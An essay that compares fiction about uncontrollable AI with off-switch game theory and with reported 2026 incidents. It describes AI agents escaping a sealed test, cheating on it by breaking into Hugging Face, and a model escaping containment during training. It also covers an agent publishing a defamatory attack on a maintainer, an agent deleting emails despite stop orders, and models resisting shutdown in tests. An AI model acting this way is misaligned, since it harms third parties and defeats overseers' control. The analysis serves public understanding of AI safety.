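| *System Shock* (1994) | Built-in rule | Fails | An executive has a hacker remove it |
| *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) | Hostile counter-program | Fails | P-1's author designed it to avoid detection |
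| *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) | Sealed testing | Barely works | Spartacus changes its mind in time |
| *WarGames* (1983) | Persuasion | Works | WOPR learns that nobody can win |
| *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) | Upbringing | Works | People spend years on it |

### Colossus, a machine without an off switch

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States of North America deliberately leaves out an off switch when it gives a computer control of its nuclear weapons. Professor Charles Forbin's team has built the computer inside the Rocky Mountains. The President thinks the country will be safer if control belongs to a machine that has no emotions and that nobody can break into, so he makes the transfer irreversible. Forbin has doubts about giving any machine absolute military power, but the President is glad to be rid of the burden. In the film version, *Colossus: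 The Forbin Project* (1970), the computer also has its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat.

Colossus soon announces that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and asks to talk to it. Both governments agree, and the computers begin with elementary mathematics but are soon exchanging scientific theories too advanced and too fast for anyone to follow. The two leaders worry about military secrets and cut the link. When they refuse to restore it, each computer fires a missile at the other's country, and neither will shoot the missiles down until the link is back. The leaders restore it, but too late to save thousands of people.

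Forbin then looks for a part of the system that people still handle. The missiles need regular maintenance, and crews can secretly disable the warheads while servicing them. Colossus watches Forbin constantly through cameras and microphones, so he passes messages to the others through his colleague Cleo Markham, with whom he pretends to have an affair. In the film, his programmers also try to overload the computer with a doctored version of an ordinary test program. The attempt fails, and Colossus has the programmers responsible executed. In the novel, it detects the sabotage of the missiles, sets off a tampered warhead in its silo, and fires a missile at Los Angeles as punishment. It assures Forbin that in time he will respect and even love it. He answers "Never!", but the book's last word is "Never?"

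Colossus does prevent war, as the President wanted. Its makers expected an enemy to attack its power, wiring and operators, so they put all of these out of reach. That protection works just as well against an owner who has changed his mind. But the President's original worry was also reasonable, because an off switch is safe only if everyone who can reach it can be trusted. In Jones's sequels, Martians disable Colossus because they want half of the Earth's oxygen and the computer is in their way.

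In these stories, an off switch works only when someone can physically reach the machine and is willing to stop it. Bowman meets both conditions when he disconnects HAL. Leinster's technicians could shut down the tank that makes Joe so powerful, but they don't dare because the country can't do without it. Gabe can cut Pi's power while she is only on his servers, but he won't because he loves her.

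### Archos and the sealed room

Confinement fails almost at once in Daniel H. Wilson's *Robopocalypse* (2011). To see how far an AI can develop, Professor Nicholas Wasserman creates Archos, a program that can gain knowledge faster than anything before it. He talks to it in a sealed laboratory room. Archos tells him that it is fascinated by life, that it will take over the pursuit of knowledge, and that he has made humanity obsolete by creating it. When Wasserman tries to destroy it, Archos kills him by removing the oxygen from the room.

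Wasserman is sealed in the same room as Archos and the air supply. The seal, which was meant to protect the rest of the world, makes it easy for Archos to kill the only person who knows what Archos is and wants to stop it.

Archos then tests people's reactions by taking over a few machines. A domestic robot attacks the staff of a frozen yogurt shop. When Congresswoman Laura Perez proposes a law to protect people from robots, a talking doll attacks her ten-year-old daughter, Mathilda. Months later, driverless cars start hunting pedestrians, lifts drop their passengers, and planes crash into busy streets. The robots put millions of survivors into labour camps.

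The survivors win by breaking Archos's connections. An English teenager destroys the tower Archos uses to jam satellites, so that scattered groups can talk to each other. A Japanese repairman frees his android companion, Mikiko, from Archos's control, and she transmits a signal that frees other androids. One of these, Nine Oh Two, fights its way into Archos's bunker in Alaska and disables the antenna that connects Archos to its armies, much as Gabe unplugs Pi's modem, then destroys the computer. This works because Archos is still in one place. Cutting one antenna would not have stopped P-1, which had copied itself onto thousands of machines.

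### Rules that work too well

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is about robots whose built-in rule never fails. Underhill sells simple household robots in a small town. He finds a competitor's shop full of small black robots, far more advanced than his, which call themselves humanoids. This rule, their Prime Directive, is "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They work free of charge, replace the police officers and bank tellers, and put Underhill out of business.

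Then the humanoids begin to protect people from everything. They watch everything people do and forbid any activity that might be dangerous. They don't allow suicide. If people resist or are unhappy, the humanoids operate on their brains to make them content.

Underhill's lodger, an old man called Sledge, turns out to be the robots' inventor. Years earlier, on the planet Wing IV, he discovered a new physical force, which led to a war that destroyed his world. He built the humanoids out of grief, to keep people safe from each other, and made sure nobody could turn them to other uses. Now he is hiding from them. He and Underhill try to destroy the humanoids' centre on Wing IV with a beam, but fail. The humanoids take Sledge away for surgery, and he comes back with no memory of his past, saying he is happy. They drive Underhill home, where he sits with folded hands because he has nothing left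 to do.

Serving and obeying conflict with guarding whenever somebody wants to do something risky, and the humanoids always choose guarding. They count an injury as harm but not the loss of a person's freedom. Sledge could have corrected this if he had kept a way to change the rule. He made the same mistake as the builders of Colossus, and for a similarly good reason. He made the rule unchangeable so that nobody could corrupt his machines, but this also prevented him from improving them.

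Williamson said in 1991 that the feeling behind the story came from his early childhood on an isolated ranch in Mexico. His mother was terrified of the place and kept him too long in a crib his father had built, which became a psychological prison. He felt frustrated by people he couldn't hate because he loved them. This may be why the humanoids are so disturbing without being cruel: they sincerely want to help, so appealing to their kindness can't change what they do.

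Other machines get round their rules instead of obeying them too well. According to IAP's *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), the supercomputer VIKI in the film *I, Robot* (2004) reinterprets its safety laws and concludes that it must take away people's free will to protect them. The result is close to the humanoids' rule, which a better-worded law might have prevented, but a machine that is free to reinterpret its laws could also reinterpret the better wording. Neither better wording nor a way to prevent reinterpretation would have helped with SHODAN, whose rules worked until a man with access to her code removed them.

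### Counter-programs and sealed tests

In *The Adolescence of P-1*, the "killer" program that Gregory sends after his creation would have to be better at finding programs than P-1 is at hiding. Gregory also can't tell whether it has worked, because P-1 would be silent whether it was hiding or had been deleted.

The freed androids in *Robopocalypse* do better than Gregory's killer. Archos's parasites can take over the bodies of dead soldiers but not robots, so the androids can reach a bunker that human troops can't. But the people who depend on the android Nine Oh Two have no control over it. The book gives them good reasons to trust it to remain friendly after the war, but if they were wrong, they would have a second runaway AI. A counter-program strong enough to defeat a dangerous program may need controlling too.

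In *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, Hogan's scientists test their program, Spartacus, in a sealed environment to learn how it behaves before the whole world depends on it. This is the most sensible plan in any of these stories, but it doesn't protect the people sealed in with the program. Dark Horse also raises the possibility that Spartacus will attack Earth, in which case the seal wouldn't have protected anyone else either.

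A successful test would also have shown only that the program was safe under the conditions the scientists tried. HAL and SHODAN both worked safely until somebody changed the conditions they operated under. A test also protects people only if somebody is prepared to stop the project when the result is bad, and nobody at Aperture Science was.

### Bringing up a program

Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) has no uprising. The software company Blue Gamma hires Ana, a former zookeeper, to train "digients", digital beings it sells as virtual pets. They have some intelligence, speak simply, and learn from the people who spend time with them. Derek, who designs them, becomes Ana's friend. Over the years the digients grow cleverer and develop personalities, and she becomes very attached to one called Jax.

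Blue Gamma goes bankrupt, and the digients are later cut off from the wider internet. This is confinement of a kind, but nobody intends it as a safety measure, and it mainly hurts the digients, who lose most of their social contact. Their remaining owners can't afford to move them to a new system. To raise the money, they could put the digients to work or look for sympathetic donors. A company that makes sexual companions will also pay for the right to alter the digients for its customers. Ana and Derek disagree about whether a digient can consent to this. Derek's digient does consent, and Derek sells the rights. Ana goes on raising Jax without knowing what being an adult would mean for him.

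Owners can suspend their digients at any time, so they always have a way to control them. Ana hardly needs it, because Jax has grown up with people and has no wish to harm them. She wants him to be able to make his own decisions rather than simply obey her, and she has to judge how many mistakes to let him make. For most of the story, people threaten the digients more than the reverse.

Chiang is unusually frank that the method is slow and expensive, and that it depends on people who don't lose interest in their pets. But he never tests it in the hardest case, where Jax would be much more capable than Ana and disagree with her about something important. Gabe is fond of Pi as well, but he wants to sell her, he is often distracted, and she has nobody else to learn from. Ana's affection for Jax would achieve little without her years of attention.

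Persuasion is quicker, but it has to appeal to something the program already wants. WOPR wants to win, so it gives up nuclear war when it finds that no plan wins. Spartacus wants to survive and stops fighting when it recognises other beings that want the same. Pi might lose her reason to attack Gabe in the same way. These arguments work by correcting a program's beliefs, so they wouldn't work on GLaDOS, who already understands exactly what she is doing.

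### Why a harmless goal can lead to resistance

In many of these stories, a machine resists being switched off because it is proud, frightened or angry, but a machine could resist without any of these feelings. In a radio talk in 1951, the computing pioneer Alan Turing suggested that people might keep clever machines in their place "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Science* in 1960 that a machine could act too fast for people to intervene, so they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

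Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, went further and argued that even a harmless purpose could make a sufficiently advanced system hard to stop. He called self-preservation a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". A system that can't finish its task while it is off will choose to stay on if it can see a way to do so without giving up too much.

Almost any task gives a program a reason to resist being shut down. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Colossus can't prevent war while it is disconnected, and the humanoids can't guard anyone if Sledge destroys them, so both could resist their makers without any ill will.

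A system that can predict what people will do to it, and act on the prediction, can have a reason to resist being switched off even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. Some critics say a machine would need such programming. They are right about a program that knows nothing about its own power supply, such as an ordinary chess program, because it can't look for a way to stay on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares found Omohundro's reasoning compelling but mainly philosophical, and tried to give it a mathematical form in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*.

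### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for a machine that would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. They imagined a robot that wants only what is best for a particular person but isn't certain what that is. The robot can take an action immediately, without asking her; switch itself off; or defer to her by proposing the action and letting her allow it or press the off switch. She knows whether the action would be good for her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a lottery in which the action's value is drawn at random, the person sees the result, and the robot knows only the odds.

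Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 20% chance of being worth −20. On average, the robot's choices are worth:

- **Acting:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 8 − 4 = 4
- **Switching itself off:** 0
- **Deferring:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring is worth twice as much as acting, because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which avoids an average loss of 0.2 × 20 = 4. If she presses the switch, that is evidence that the action would have harmed her, and harming her was never the robot's goal. The robot therefore has no reason to resist, and it has a positive reason to keep the switch working.

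People make mistakes, though. Suppose that she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−20) = 8 − 8*e* − 4*e* = 8 − 12*e*.

Deferring is worth more than 4 only if *e* is less than one third. If she is wrong one time in ten, deferring is worth 6.8 and the robot should still ask. If she is only guessing, deferring is worth 2, and a robot acting in her interest does better to ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

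The result also depends on how sure the robot is. If the gains and losses stay the same but the action is more likely to be good, the robot should put up with fewer mistakes:

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring is better if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% of the time |
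| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by asking a perfect judge and loses by asking a fallible one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a version where the robot must estimate the person's wishes from what she communicates. If she is fallible, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

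These sums are simplified by using a single error rate. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the person rarely makes a mistake when a lot is at stake, which gives the robot more reason to trust her about serious dangers. They also found that making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem. A robot with too little confidence in its estimates is safe but not very useful, and it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

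Hogan's Spartacus violates the assumption that the robot wants only what is best for the person. Its makers programmed it to survive, so it loses something when it is switched off, whether or not shutting it down benefits them. Suppose the robot cares about the person as before, but also loses *c* points when it is switched off. A person with perfect judgment will switch it off 20% of the time, so deferring is worth 8 − 0.2*c* to the robot, while acting is still worth 4. The robot will defer only if *c* is less than 20. If *c* is 30, it will act, even though deferring would be better for the person.

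Spartacus is further from the model than that, because at first it has no interest in anyone's welfare and doesn't know that people exist. The robot in the game learns from a pressed switch because the person who pressed it knows something, and it would learn nothing from a lightning strike. To Spartacus, Dyer's attacks on the power supply are like lightning strikes, so building new circuits is a sensible response.

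HAL raises a different problem, which is that he knows something his crew doesn't. The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed this assumption and worked through an example about deleting files. A woman's computer has an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has a piece of code that works on only one of them, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely and have these values if the code runs:

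| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing gets deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, she has to decide without knowing whether its code is old or new. Her best policy is to say yes on the new system and no on the old one, which is worth an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. But the assistant can do better by running old code without asking, since that can't do much damage, and asking only about new code. Her policy stays the same, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the best assistant for a perfectly rational person sometimes acts without asking.

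Garber and colleagues also proved that the assistant can safely leave every decision to the person if it can tell her everything it has observed. HAL's superiors had forbidden him to disclose everything. In some cases, a limited channel of communication makes the best assistant defer less often than it would with none. Giving the person more information, or the AI less, can also reduce how often it defers.

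### Do fictional failures count as evidence?

Control fails or backfires in six of the eleven works in the first table, and a longer list would include many more failures. None of this shows that real machines are hard to control. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that whenever he brought up advanced AI, people answered with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They treated the films as history rather than prophecy, as if building a clever AI had already led to nuclear war on another planet.

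A novelist usually needs the first attempt to shut the program down to fail, because otherwise the story would end too early. Suppose that first attempt would fail in 90% of stories if real machines were hard to control, and also in 90% if they were easy to control, because readers enjoy the same plots either way. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of these two figures, 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1. A ratio of 1 means the failures should not change anyone's mind about how hard real machines are to control, and reading a hundred more such stories would not help.

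The outcome of a story may have little to do with its machines, as the history of "With Folded Hands" shows. In 1948 Williamson wrote a longer version, later published as *The Humanoids*, in which people defeat the robots with psychic powers. He changed the ending because his editor, John W. Campbell, wanted a new one, not because of any discovery about robots.

Yudkowsky thought stories could limit which futures readers consider, as well as distort their estimates. A forecaster can assign probabilities to many possibilities, but a storyteller has to choose one and fill it with detail. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. Readers who start from one detailed story then ask whether the future will be like that, and skip the harder work of thinking up alternatives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Yudkowsky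 quotes, asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such an end may be more probable than a heroic victory over robots, but it would be less entertaining to watch.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, replied in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010) that a story can be useful without being evidence. People have limited time and imagination, so they overlook possibilities that a perfect reasoner would already have considered. A novel can draw their attention to one that deserved some weight all along, but they still have to use facts from outside the novel to work out how much weight it deserves.

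One of Dai's commenters objected that in a sane world people would get such ideas from serious analysis, by asking what could happen instead of what would make an entertaining story. That would be better, and the off-switch game is an example of such analysis. But about sixty years before Omohundro's paper, Williamson described machines that nobody could correct.

A mechanism in a story can be checked separately from the plot. *Colossus* suggests that whatever keeps an enemy from stopping a machine may also keep its owner from stopping it. An engineer can look for this problem in the plans of a real system without knowing the novel's plot. The survival drive passes a similar check, because the argument for it applies to a coffee robot as well as to a villain. Archos's claim that humanity is obsolete fails, because Wilson gives no reason why a program that learned a great deal about life would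 reach that conclusion, and a reader who finds it convincing is relying on the character.

Checking the stories' mechanisms one by one doesn't correct for the ones that writers leave out. Writers prefer failures that involve a chase or an argument with the machine, and they give little space to duller ones. In "A Logic Named Joe", the most realistic obstacle is the country's dependence on the tank, but Leinster gives it only a few lines before returning to the repairman's search for Joe.

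## Have real AI systems behaved like the programs in these stories?

Some have, though usually for more ordinary reasons than in the novels. In 2026, AI agents, which take actions through software as well as answering questions, got out of a sealed test at OpenAI and broke into another company's computers to look for the test answers. Another agent, which one person was running as an experiment, published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. But nobody has built a leading AI model at home, as Gabe builds Pi, and doing so would cost far more than a hobbyist could afford.

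### What one person can make

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI of the cost of the most expensive training run to date. By July 2026 the figure was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the level in 2023, when GPT-4 came out. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, too much for all but the best-funded organisations.

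The final training run is also the smaller part of what a company spends on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the runs that produced released models. Much of the rest paid for experiments, generating training data and models that the company never released. A company that follows the leaders can spend less. The Chinese firm MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year, and about 23% of that, or $32 million, went to final runs, which is still more than Gabe could afford.

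Running his computer for longer wouldn't help Gabe. According to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), the largest model known in January 2025 took about 45,000 times as many calculations as one high-end graphics card can do in a year. To match it, Gabe would need to run 45,000 cards for a year or one card for 45,000 years, and that model was already old by the end of 2026.

He wouldn't need to train one, though, because he could download an open-weight model that a company has already paid to train. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The largest are too big for an ordinary home computer, but in August 2025 Epoch AI reported that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run smaller models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Small models are more likely to be tuned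 for particular tests, so the real gap may be somewhat longer.

A present-day Gabe would therefore download a language model and write only what surrounds it, such as its instructions, its memory, and its connections to his email and bank. Since early 2026, much of that has been available ready-made too. OpenClaw, a free program by Peter Steinberger, runs continuously on the user's own computer. It passes instructions from ordinary messaging apps to a language model, which can then send emails, fill in forms and change the user's calendar. The model may run on the same computer or on a company's servers. Earlier agent software was for people who could write code, but United Nations University notes that OpenClaw made such agents usable by anyone who could type a WhatsApp message.

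Using OpenClaw doesn't require a gifted programmer like the one who sets off the plot of *Little Computer People*. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) explains that once a model has access to many tools, a small error or faulty assumption can lead to an irreversible action. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes how industry warnings, government advisories and confirmed breaches followed one another within one quarter.

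### Agents that people ran themselves

In an early and not very serious case, an anonymous user set up an agent called ChaosGPT in April 2023 and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the Web for powerful weapons and posted about them on Twitter, but achieved nothing.

In February 2026, an agent did more with much milder instructions. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, as a volunteer. An account called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement in response to a request that the maintainers had labelled a good first task (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh saw that an AI agent had written the code and rejected it because the project requires a human who understands each change.

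The agent then looked through Shambaugh's past work and personal information and published a long post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. It said he was protecting "his little fiefdom" and presented some invented details as facts. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh took this as an attempt to bully him into accepting the code. The attempt failed, but he thought it would have worked on the right person. The agent later apologised and went on offering code to other projects.

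The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, and called it a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix errors in scientific software and blog about its work, then mostly left it alone. When the agent reported other people's comments, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared.

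The agent's personality came from a text file, in which somebody had written that it was a "scientific programming God". In Surlak-Ramsey's novel, the programmer is the one who thinks he is a god. The file also included instructions not to back down when it was right and not to let people intimidate it. A built-in rule was roughly to be decent and keep private things private, but the agent didn't follow it. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the whole file was.

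The agent may not have acted alone. Shambaugh gives 75% odds that it wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. The agent's code, attack and apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and it did the research faster than a person could have, which suggests it acted on its own. But the operator is anonymous, nobody outside has seen the full logs, and the personality file could be fake. Shambaugh thinks the distinction matters little to victims, since harassment now takes little effort either way. It matters more for a comparison with fiction, because his odds leave about a one in four chance that a human was responsible for the attack.

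Shambaugh also points out that no central authority can shut these agents down, because the software is on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. MJ Rathbun's operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent could be shut down, but only by the operator, who left it running for six days after the attack.

In the same month, a director at Meta named Yue had a different kind of off-switch problem when her OpenClaw agent began deleting her emails in bulk. Her instruction should have kept it from deleting emails without permission, but the software summarises the older parts of a long conversation to make room for new text, and the summary left her instruction out (TechBriefly, 2026). She typed "STOP OPENCLAW" and other orders, but more than 200 emails were gone before the agent acknowledged its mistake.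 The agent was not hostile to her. A typed command is a poor off switch because it works only if the program obeys, and people need an off switch when the program has stopped obeying.

In March, during the same spring as the matplotlib attack, 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* described another agent, which had written several blog posts complaining about the editors who banned it. Language models are trained on many complaints by people who felt that a website had treated them unfairly, so they can easily produce similar ones.

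### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack to decide what safeguards they need. In July 2026 it set many agents to work on separate hacking puzzles, in environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. It left out many of the safeguards included in the versions its customers use. Most of the trouble came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

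OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got round the isolation, left messages for one another on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, along with login details for its internal messaging. Some copied private test material to a public page. Other agents took control of part of OpenAI's research network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service.

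Booth (2026) recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face called the police about a break-in before it knew who was responsible, and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed something odd on its own network three days later and linked it to the break-in on 20 July. The immediate damage was limited, and OpenAI's customers lost nothing, but Booth adds that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) introduced the incident as the kind of event "once seen only in science fiction".

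OpenAI concluded that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 puzzles, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the puzzles that the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents seldom gave up on a puzzle that looked impossible, and some tried increasingly risky ways to get the answer.

Most of the agents already had the answer. But they had read a public description of the test, which said a correct answer counted only if the solver had reached it in the intended way, and many kept attacking Hugging Face because of this condition. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they reached the answer, so the break-in didn't improve their scores. The agents acted on a false belief, which makes them more like Pi than like HAL or SHODAN.

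Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents were hostile to Hugging Face. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. One paused over the harm to real systems, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission. Others refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Fiction usually gives a rogue machine a single personality and will, but these agents took different sides even though they ran largely on the same model.

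OpenAI's staff also had chances to stop it. One team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the staff who dealt with a related security problem in July didn't realise how much it mattered. They accidentally wiped the board while rebuilding a damaged system, and by 8 July the agents had made a new one. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. It also had a monitoring system that would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but OpenAI wasn't running it on these tests. SHODAN loses her constraints because of a corrupt executive, whereas OpenAI had a respectable reason for leaving its safeguards off, which was to measure what the models could do.

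The company called the incident a "warning shot" and paused some of its training. On 20 September, another of its research models escaped containment during training. The model was supposed to identify a person from public information. When its search tools failed, it found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Origo's *Aggasztó dolgot művelt az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája, inkább leállították* (2026) reports that an employee saw the alert within three minutes. But the automatic stop didn't work, and it wasn't clear whether anyone should stop the model by hand, so it ran for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links this second escape to a new pause in training.

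Origo also describes a case that the security researcher Rowan Howard-Jones investigated. Between April and June, agents apparently linked to OpenAI probed a United Nations statistics system more than 16,000 times for public economic data. When their requests failed, the agents began disguising them to get past a filter that, as far as Howard-Jones could tell, didn't exist.

In July, OpenAI's agents were out of control mainly while the company hadn't noticed what they were doing. It could stop them once the right people knew.

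### Did any of them want to survive?

Some models have resisted being shut down in tests, and researchers disagree about why. Palisade Research, which ran such tests in 2025, considered a survival drive a possible explanation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the models had misread the task and treated finishing their work as the more important order. When the two researchers stated plainly that the shutdown came first, the resistance stopped. Palisade replied that in its own tests some models had kept interfering despite a clear instruction.

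If models resist shutdown because they misread their instructions, clearer instructions should end the resistance in every model. So far they have reduced it but not always ended it. Some models may therefore have a weak drive to stay switched on, or a habit of finishing tasks that is strong enough to override an order. The July break-in fits the habit explanation better. OpenAI lists four patterns behind it, none of which is a drive to stay switched on: cheating, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents.

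### How much do they learn?

Pi changes as she argues with Gabe. As of December 2026, most AI models in public use don't change in that way. Their developers set the weights, the numbers inside the model, during training and don't change them afterward. A model can use what the user said earlier in a conversation because the software gives it the earlier text again with each new message, but it retains nothing from the conversation once that text is gone.

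Agents get a longer memory from written notes, which the software saves and shows to the model at the start of the next session. MJ Rathbun's file included the line "Each session, you wake up fresh" and an invitation to update the file as the agent learned who it was. An agent can change a good deal this way while its weights stay the same. The operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared, and Shambaugh thinks the agent may have added some of the combative lines itself. Yue's agent wrote itself a rule against making bulk changes to email without approval. An owner can read such notes and delete a bad line, which Gabe can't do with Pi's opinion of him, but a useful line can be lost just as easily.

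More lasting changes need retraining, in which developers adjust the weights and release a new version. One common method rewards successful attempts, much as Michie rewarded his matchboxes with beads, but it can also reinforce unwanted behavior. In a training run that contributed to the model behind the July break-in, OpenAI found that the model looked for hidden files and probed the limits of its tools more often, and that training then reinforced these attempts. The model had learned this behavior before the test began, from rewards that OpenAI had set.

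### Can any of them feel?

Nobody has settled whether AI systems are conscious or have moral status. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its Claude models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. By December 2026 he was also warning that models would become very hard to control if they were taught in training that their welfare mattered.

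Readers of Shambaugh's account of the attack had the same disagreement. One thought the agent was conscious and its feelings had been hurt, and another replied that chatbots aren't sentient. The agent's post doesn't settle the question, because a model trained on human writing can produce an angry complaint whether or not it feels anything. HAL's plea that he is afraid would be equally weak evidence if a present-day model made it.

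As with Pi, the harm doesn't depend on the answer. Shambaugh compares the agent to a burglar, saying it makes no difference whether a man who breaks into your house is a career criminal or just trying it out.

### Feature by feature

| Feature of the stories | Real AI systems, December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One person creates a leading AI model | Absent | The costliest training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars |
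| One person runs a capable agent at home | Present | OpenClaw and open-weight models |
| The program learns from experience | Partly present | Agents rewrite their notes, but lasting changes usually need retraining |
| It acts against its makers' wishes | Present | OpenAI's agents in July and September 2026 |
| It gets out of confinement | Present | The same incidents |
| It turns on a particular person | Partly present | The attack on Shambaugh, if nobody ordered it |
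| It decides for itself to destroy people | Absent | ChaosGPT had the goal only because its user supplied it |
| It resists being switched off | Partly present | Some models in tests, for disputed reasons |
| Nobody can stop it | Absent | OpenAI stopped its agents, though late |
| It understands physical consequences | Partly present | In 2025 tests, models explained dangers better than they noticed them during a task |
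| It is sentient | Unresolved | No agreed test exists |

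## Do these stories affect the public and the people who build AI?

In August 2026, the consultancy Engagious described the Hugging Face break-in to groups of American conservatives and liberals, most of whom had never heard of it. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants brought up *2001*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Maximum Overdrive* and specific episodes of *Star Trek*. The consultancy's script had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, which may have prompted these answers.

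The stories clearly give people pictures and names for what might go wrong with AI. There is much less evidence that they make the public afraid of it. AI researchers often say that fiction influenced them, but few can point to research that would have been different without it.

### What people take from the films

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students at universities in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after ChatGPT had appeared. They excluded science and engineering students, and only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction. Each student imagined a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and separately said what they expected to happen.

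The students described bad futures easily, and about a third used a film as shorthand, assuming that the interviewer would know what they meant. Asked for a negative future, one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were vaguer and closer to the present, with better healthcare and robots that do the washing-up. Fifty students brought up science fiction without prompting. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight others said that science fiction had not influenced them, although seven of them had mentioned it.

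Few of them expected the films to come true. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic, but most thought it exaggerated a real problem. They usually placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few found the films so gloomy that they reacted by becoming more hopeful about AI. The students in the later group, many of whom had used ChatGPT, relied less on films and talked more about jobs and misinformation.

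Vicsek and Pinter conclude that people lack stories about good futures, and that this limits what they can imagine and therefore work towards. The interviewees found bad futures easier to describe, but that doesn't show that films are the reason. Trouble may simply be easier to describe than contentment, and several students gave much the same explanation for why the films are so bleak. The sample was also small and consisted of young, educated people in one city.

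### Do the films make people afraid?

Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether science fiction affects opinions about autonomous weapons, which can attack without a person making the final decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of exploiting people's memories of films. Carpenter and Young describe their test in Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their work. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots". Half the sample first said which science-fiction films and series they had seen, then gave their opinion of the weapons. The other half answered the film questions afterwards.

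Neither the label nor the reminder of films made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened opposition among the keenest fans. When people explained their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical objections.

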